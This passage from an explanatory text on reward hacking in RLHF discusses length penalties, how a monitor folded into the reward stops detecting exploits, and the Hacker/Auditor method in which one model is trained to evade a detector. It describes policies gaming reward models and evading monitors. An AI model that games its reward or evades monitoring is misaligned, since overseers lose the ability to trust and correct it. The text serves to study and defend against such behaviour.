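where m is the difference in implicit reward. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer, the length term supplies 0.5 of the lead, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. At the start of training, when m = 0, such a pair pulls on the policy with a strength of 0.38. A pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens shorter pulls with 0.62, and without the penalty both would pull with 0.50.

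Since α is in units of reward per token, it can start at the measured slope of the proxy reward minus the slope that the gold measure supports. Using the whole proxy slope would also penalise length that improves answers.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty kept lengths much closer to the reference policy's. Policies trained with it had higher win rates than policies held to the same average length by a strong KL penalty, by close to 20% on the dialogue data and 15% on Reddit summaries. When lengths weren't matched, the length penalty made no significant difference to win rates. It therefore shortened answers with little loss of quality, but didn't make them better overall.

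Rafailov and colleagues then tested the same penalty on summaries over a range of KL budgets. Win rates still rose and then fell as the budget grew, and they suggest that the penalty might make overoptimization worse. With tight budgets, the penalised policy did worse than the unpenalised one. Both studies used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, so the penalty's effect on much larger models remains an open question.

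These results are compatible because length is one of several features that a policy can exploit, and removing it leaves the others. A length penalty can even strengthen one of them, as it did with confidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. After adding a length penalty, a developer should expect the length alarm to stop firing and should watch the other features more closely.

### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

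Any monitor can become a penalty in the same way, but this makes it less useful as a monitor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs exploit a bias and a monitor detects 90 of them. If the reward penalises detected outputs, training removes those 90 but does not discourage the other 10, which still earn high rewards. If outputs like those 10 increase to 100 in every 1,000, the policy exploits the reward as much as before, but the monitor detects almost none of them.

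Token counts measure length reliably. Normal counts are also some evidence that the policy hasn't started to exploit its reward model, but once a length penalty is added, they mainly show that the penalty works.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a monitor for this pressure by first training two models against each other. A language model called the Hacker is rewarded for high scores from a fixed reward model and for avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's hidden states and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. It learns from preferred responses in the original data and from suspicious Hacker outputs, including older ones it had failed to detect.

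The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

proxy reward × (Auditor's probability)².

A response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps only 4%. The formula works only with positive rewards, because multiplying a reward of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08. A developer whose reward model gives negative scores would have to rescale them first.

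On a summarisation task with Llama-3.1-8B, the method kept length close to the starting model's without lowering the quality measures:

| Training | Average length in tokens | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 142 | 22.8 | – |
| PPO | 341 | 24.1 | 56.2% |
| Reward model ensemble | 219 | 23.6 | 58.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 184 | 23.8 | 61.3% |
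| Auditor in the reward | 157 | 25.0 | 67.2% |

When the Auditor was trained against a Hacker with only a weak incentive to avoid detection, the later policy's summaries averaged 190 tokens. With five times the incentive, they averaged 157. Doubling the incentive again shortened them only to 151 and lowered ROUGE-L to 23.9. A monitor that will be used in the reward therefore seems to work better if it has already been trained against a model that was trained to evade it.

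That doesn't establish that the Auditor remains a good monitor afterwards. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so a policy could get around it too. They judge the final policies by length, ROUGE-L and GPT-4o's preferences, and report no test of whether the Auditor still recognises exploits in those policies' outputs. Even before that stage, the Auditor ranked a genuine response above a length exploit only about 79% of the time. Its examples of genuine responses also come from the preference data, so it may penalise good answers that are longer than any in those data.

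As with ensembles, the developer should keep another monitor out of the reward, preferably one that uses different information. If the Auditor shapes the reward, for example, word rankings and fresh human judgements can be kept out of it. Using the outside monitor to choose among 20 checkpoints optimises against it to some extent, but far less than thousands of training steps would. If its readings worsen while the penalised monitor raises no alarm, the policy has probably changed in a way that the penalised monitor doesn't detect.
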